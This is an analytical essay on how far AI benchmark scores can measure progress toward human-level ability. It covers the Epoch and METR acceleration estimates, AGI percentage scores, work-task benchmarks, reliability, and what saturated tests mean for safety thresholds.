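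Their disagreement can be tested on 2024, when the index began to rise faster. Companies were then releasing the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis observes that a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of the older ones. The index may have sped up because its mix of tests shifted toward what the new models were good at. METR's suite similarly combines a set of short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend bends at about the point where models move from one to the other. If the mix of tests caused both changes, the two measures share a flaw, and neither can be used to confirm the other.

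Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration on four measures and found it on all but WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Lewis takes this as evidence that the acceleration is an artifact, since WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope. Epoch AI offers two other explanations. The models take the test without external tools, a setting recent training has not focused on, and only about a year of earlier data exists, so a real change could have gone undetected. Both accounts fit the result, but Epoch AI also accepts that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that the speedup may not extend to other work.

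### A finding that rests on the slope

The most consequential claim based on such a scale is that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The main public evidence uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, known as AECI. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that, since October 2025, the company's models have improved on that index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

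The figure is a ratio of two slopes, so it doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero or unit. It does depend on whether a point near the top of the index represents as much ability as a point lower down. For the finding to disappear, each point above the October 2025 level would have to represent about half as much ability as each point below it.

Lewis's correlation of 0.97 does not rule out a doubling of the index's slope, whether from faster progress or a stretched scale. If models are evenly spaced by rank and the index rises twice as fast over the upper half of them as over the lower half, the correlation between index and rank is still about 0.99.

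That possibility is not yet an explanation. The change in benchmarks that Lewis describes happened around 2024, well before the break that METR measured. A skeptic would need to identify a similar change in the tests around October 2025, and the public material doesn't show one. The index may still favor the kind of work that improved most. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It also says the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

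The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that an earlier estimate from Anthropic was about 1.7, and that it rose to 1.9 once METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, one could argue that the rate stayed the same apart from a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, but that is hard to argue with the unreleased models added.

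*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's points with different trend lines and finds that a middle reading, a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. A jump and a lasting change of pace have very different implications for forecasts, because a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead while a jump adds to it only once. There is only about a year of data after October 2025, covering a handful of models, so the choice between them depends on judgment as well as on the fit.

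Besides using the index, METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. It regards much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Outsiders can't check how strongly the evidence supports the slope, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster.

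## What a small remaining gap says about nearness to human level

To forecast when AI will reach human level, people need to estimate how far it has to go and how fast it is improving. They often use a test to estimate the distance. If newer models have closed 77% of the gap between an old model's score and the human score, people conclude that AI is 77% of the way to human level.

Besides representative tasks and an interval scale, that conclusion requires a human score from the right people and a model that does as well in ordinary use as it did on the test. Saying a model is some fraction "of the way" to human level also requires a starting point, and the choice of one is arbitrary. If people are at 4 on some scale of ability and a model has improved from 1 to 2, it has covered a third of the distance to human level. Measured from an older model at 0, it has covered half.

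Even with the starting point fixed at 1, different tests of the same skill give very different results. The table assumes that the tests have no faulty questions and that scores follow the logistic curve behind the Epoch index. The easy test has a difficulty of 1 and the hard test has a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 2. The broad test has a difficulty of 3, and its slope is 0.5 because its questions range from very easy to very hard.

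| Test | Model at 1 | Model at 2 | Humans at 4 | Gap closed at 2 | Gap closed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 88% | 99.8% | 77% | 97% |
| Broad | 27% | 38% | 62% | 31% | 65% |
| Hard | 0.2% | 1.8% | 50% | 3% | 23% |
| True share of the distance | | | | 33% | 67% |

The broad test comes close to the truth because the model and the humans are both on the middle stretch of a gentle curve, where it is almost straight. On the easy test, the model soon answers nearly everything and has little room to improve its score, although people are still far ahead in ability. On the hard test, the same progress has barely raised its score.

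Averaging does not fix this. The mean of the easy and broad tests is 54%, and adding the hard test lowers it to 37%, which is close to the true value only because the errors happen to cancel. Someone who knew each test's slope and difficulty could correct the distortion, but estimating them requires results from many systems and relies on the assumption about the curve that Lewis disputes.

The distortion can also change direction on a single test as the model improves. On a test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, the model closes 24% of the score gap after covering a third of the distance to human level, and 76% after covering two thirds. If the model improves at a constant rate, its score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

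### A percentage of the way to AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most carefully argued percentage of this kind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It bases its score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people who take many different mental tests.

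The theory supplies ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points and divided into narrower skills. For example, the 10 points for general knowledge split evenly among common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
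| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their fixed standard by arguing that people keep changing what they mean by AGI, which makes debates about how far away it is unproductive. A fixed standard at least lets people argue about the same thing. They test narrow skills separately so that strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. They also specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can check a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. The score covers thinking, not physical skill, and they say it does not directly predict automation.

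The ten-ability test meets two of the premises far better than a single benchmark. Its abilities cover much more of human thinking than GPQA, and its human reference is explicit, though demanding. Well-educated people can often do the tasks, but a given adult may have no sense of rhythm or have forgotten calculus. Someone who could do 90% of the tasks would be 33 points ahead of GPT-5, rather than the 43 points that separate GPT-5 from a perfect score.

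The total is much weaker as a measure of distance from human level. GPT-5 scored exactly the same as GPT-4 on storing memories, retrieving them and speed, and those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points. All of the 30 points that OpenAI's models gained between 2023 and 2025 came from the other seven abilities. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in about 2028, but this forecast assumes that the three unchanged abilities start to improve as fast as the rest. One breakthrough in memory might add 10 points at once, or memory might take longer than everything else combined.

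The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, which gives memory 30% of the total because the theory divides it into three abilities. If memory counted as one ability among eight, GPT-4 would score 29% and GPT-5 65%. On knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone, they would score 60% and 97%. A geometric mean would give both models zero, since neither can store long-term memories. That zero is consistent with the definition, which requires an AI to match people in all the abilities.

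Lewis's doubt about placing people and models on a single scale also makes it unclear whether a theory of human abilities applies to machines. Hardly anyone reads and calculates as well as GPT-5 while being unable to store anything new.

Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, finds the AGI label unhelpful for this reason. On Epoch AI's podcast, he argued that AI is so uneven that it could transform the economy before it matches people at everything, so evaluators should pick the abilities that matter and test those. Burnham was more open to the idea. He thought a very large and expensive collection of benchmarks might work, but that this would depend on whether success at one task is good evidence of success at another. To check for this kind of generalization, an evaluator could keep two unrelated tests hidden, one of routine office work and one of video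 games, and see whether scores on both rise together. Even then, he added, a company might by chance have trained its model on something very similar to one of the tests.

### Fractions that mean something

Critics who think benchmarks can rank systems but not measure distance would stop describing scores as a "fraction of the way" to human level. Benchmark makers typically decide which tasks to include and how much each counts, so equal score gains don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Combining many benchmarks may not help much, because test makers share the same habits and pressures. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

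The same critics allow exceptions. Some measures have natural units, such as an agent's profits or the time people save by using AI. METR's time horizon also has them, although hours of human work may not be units of ability. Chess ratings have clear units, but they are specific to chess. The exception most relevant to headroom is a benchmark whose tasks are a fair sample of some real population of tasks. If an agent resolves 40% of a random sample of a company's support requests, it can resolve about 40% of all such requests, though this doesn't mean it has 40% of a support worker's ability.

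OpenAI's GDPval is among the better known attempts at such a sample. According to Transformer's news article *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, it covers 44 mainly digital occupations in nine sectors of the economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, and expert graders compared human and AI work without knowing which was which. The article adds that the sample is still far from representative of the whole American workforce.

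*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to make a benchmark representative by choosing fields according to their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Its benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where Kan and colleagues expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing leading models but would be a poor basis for a claim about how much of the economy's work AI can do.

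Even a fair sample of tasks becomes a less reliable measure once the tasks are public. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made tasks, has written a private extension of GDPval. Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% on the original tasks and 62.9% on the private ones, so its headroom grows from 14 points to 37. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest original score of the five models listed (78.6%) and the highest private one (65.3%). The private tasks may be harder, but that alone would not explain why the models' scores fell by such different amounts, from 13 to 27 points. Some developers have probably tuned their models to the public tasks more than others have.

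Adamczewski also pointed out on the podcast that OpenAI had presented GDPval as an early indicator of automation, but that productivity statistics have not shown a matching rise. Burnham thought nobody should have expected one. In GDPval, the model receives every document it needs and hands in a single file. He considers a high score good evidence that people can delegate such self-contained tasks, which matches his own experience, but little evidence about whole jobs.

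### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested the difference by giving models its own employees' work. In the first large round, in October 2026, six models were given 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, as staff do. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

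No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task in Hong's November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's capability index. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining gap is therefore 35 points if measured by average score, and 100 points if only acceptable work counts. The first figure would matter more to someone who wants a good first draft, and the second to an employer who has to redo the work. The gap also depends on which humans set the standard, since two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

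Hong and colleagues give three reasons why AI does better on benchmarks than in real work. Test makers base difficulty on what earlier AI could do rather than on what people can do. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models for the test, as schools do for college admissions exams. Epoch's evidence is narrow because it comes from a handful of tasks at one research organization whose staff did the grading. But a 17-point difference between two models of equal rank would be hard to explain if the index measured closeness to a human worker.

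The gap is larger in freelance work, but it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, each of which a professional has already completed for pay. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 now passes on 15.8%.

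A second professional would not match the first on every project, so 100% is too high a ceiling for human level. If evaluators always picked a winner and had no bias, two equally good professionals would each win half of the time. Models have closed 28% of the headroom if the ceiling is 50%, compared with 14% if it is 100%. Because ties count as passes, the true human reference is probably between 50% and 100%, and nobody can say how large the remaining gap is without having other professionals do the same projects.

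*The Real World vs the Graphs*, a commentary on forecasts, estimates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters derive from index scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI estimate is approximate because it includes the commentator's own allowance for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on newcomers' time, and an expert may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would not take long if horizons double every few months. The commentary's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

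*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November post on the blog One Useful Thing, judges nearness to human level without using a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and concludes from extended use that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The post says that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that this gap is harder to describe now that simple errors no longer explain it.

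### Right once and right every time

A single score can also hide how often a system fails at things it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that need only common sense or ordinary eyesight, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into sets of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered every variant in a question family correctly on every repeated try. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They fell short of a perfect score by about 3 points on the first measure and 14 on the second.

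The drop is smaller than random errors would produce. To get a family entirely right, a model must answer all four variants correctly on all four tries, or 16 answers in total. A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of answers would get only 61% of families entirely right (0.97¹⁶). The models' errors are therefore concentrated in a few families. Of all wrong answers, 73% involve visual perception, where longer reasoning helps much less than it does with text.

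But people would not necessarily get full marks either. A person who slipped at random on 1% of answers would get every question right in 85% of families, about the same as these models. Kelly and colleagues designed the questions for tasks that most people can do, not tasks that everyone always gets right. The result is good evidence that single-try scores overstate reliability, but much weaker evidence about whether the models are above or below human level.

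The remaining gap also depends on how the questions were selected. Each question family started from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models in the six months before launch and invites the public to submit questions that models still get wrong. Adding such questions will reopen the gap, regardless of how the models have changed.

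Requiring consistent success lowers scores more on longer tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying a TechCrunch story, describes ShellBench, which gives agents personal chores involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs of a task less than half the time. Results also depended on the software around the model. One Meta model scored 56% in one environment and 38.1% in another, so its distance from a human-level ceiling depends on the environment.

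### The gap that keeps reopening

ARC Prize says its puzzle tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Headroom on these tests has risen sharply twice, so if it measured that gap, AI would have moved away from AGI both times.

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on it. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, with AI scores below 1%. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on it and 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1. The gap to a perfect score had narrowed from 97 points to 76 on ARC-AGI-2, then started at more than 99 on ARC-AGI-3 and fallen to 0.1 within seven months. It widened between the two because the test changed,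 without any loss of ability in AI.

Some benchmark designers look for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI cannot. Finding such tasks shows that they exist, but not how many there are or how important they are. The time AI takes to approach the human-level ceiling on each version of a benchmark may be more informative than the remaining gap on any one version, because it depends less on the scoring scale. If designers could no longer find such tasks after a serious effort, that would be better evidence of nearness to human level than a high score on tasks they had already found.

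AI progressed faster in the last round than the designers expected. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would keep needing many more moves than people, even on games it could finish. But once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation calls this meaningful progress toward generalization but does not call it AGI. It said at launch that a full score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. It is now considering tests of self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people would fail those too, so a gap on such a test would no longer show a difference between AI and ordinary people.

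On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham argued that even a benchmark that models max out on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact. His example was the Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. One old list of signs that AGI had arrived included a high score on them. Models reached such a score and the world did not change overnight, but Burnham thinks it marked the point at which computers could use language flexibly, and that this mattered a great deal.

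Adamczewski was less comfortable. He said that in 2020 he would have expected AI that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than it did. He suspects that something about long, real tasks is hard to capture in a test, and that evaluators will keep making the same mistake with better benchmarks.

### Headroom that hides ability

A model can score below 100% on a benchmark and still be above human level. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores far above the experts on GPQA Diamond but short of a perfect score. On other tests, most of the missing points may come from wrong answer keys.

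Scores with a cap for each skill also do not measure improvement beyond the cap. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so later models cannot earn more. Kelly and colleagues mention two results since then, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but neither would add a point. An AI without long-term memory could never score above 90% on this scale, however far it exceeded people at research or at breaking into computers. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe current systems as narrower than educated people overall but far smarter on some tasks.

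Test conditions can also make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra seemed to have a 37-point gap left in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, but the gap nearly closed in the setup that preserves the model's reasoning.

### What safety decisions lose when the headroom is gone

Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards before they release a model with certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. To show that a model lacks such an ability, they give it tasks that should be easier than the dangerous one. If it fails, they conclude that it cannot do the dangerous task either, so the test sets an upper bound on what the model can do.

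Test results can put an upper limit on a model's ability only while the model fails. If it fails all 60 tasks on a test, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 5%, and it should be lower still on harder tasks. If it passes all 60, its success rate is probably above 95%, but the result puts no limit on how well it would do on harder tasks. A perfect score therefore removes the evidence that the model is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

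OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, as the most the test can measure. The model scored 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, but the remaining 58 points are not a safety margin, because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt on a target had an independent 42.4% chance of working, at least one of five attempts would succeed 94% of the time. The real figure is lower because the model will fail on some targets however often it tries. Danger is still better measured by whether the model can do a task in any of several tries. Success in every try is the better measure for employment, because a business needs a system that works every time.

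A model can be closer to a danger threshold on a test where its score is lower. Suppose a developer decides to act when a model scores 60%. On the easy test in the first table, a model with an ability of 0 scores 12% and needs to gain 1.2 units to reach the threshold. On the broad test, the same model scores 18% but needs to gain 3.8 units. A developer who counted percentage points would wrongly conclude that the model was further from the threshold on the easy test, where the next generation of models could pass it. It helps to set the threshold well below the level of real concern and to test during training as well as at the end.

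Anthropic had relied on tests to show that its earlier models had not reached its next safety level for AI research. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on those tests for them to rule out that it had reached that level. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. They knew the work and the model better than any benchmark maker could, but they were few, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

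The alternatives also have drawbacks. Harder tests take longer to write and need expensive human comparisons, and models may catch up before the tests are ready. Studies of how much AI helps people with a task measure something closer to the real risk, but they can take months. Outside assessors can look at a company's internal evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, but the public then has to trust a summary. Until one of these produces evidence, a developer whose model has reached the test's ceiling has no measurement to support a claim that the model lacks the ability. The cautious choice is to add the safeguards that the ability would require.

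Even a test with plenty of headroom sets a limit only for the conditions under which it was run. Epoch AI points out that testing before release cannot bound an AI that improves with practice while people are using it. Its benchmark for this has models play a long board game repeatedly, and so far they have improved little, if at all. Nobody knows how much further they would get with far more time to think. Experiments usually find that gains shrink as the budget grows, but prices keep falling, so a capability that is too expensive to use today may soon be affordable. Safety test reports should therefore include the model's budget, and developers should repeat the test when that budget becomes ordinary.
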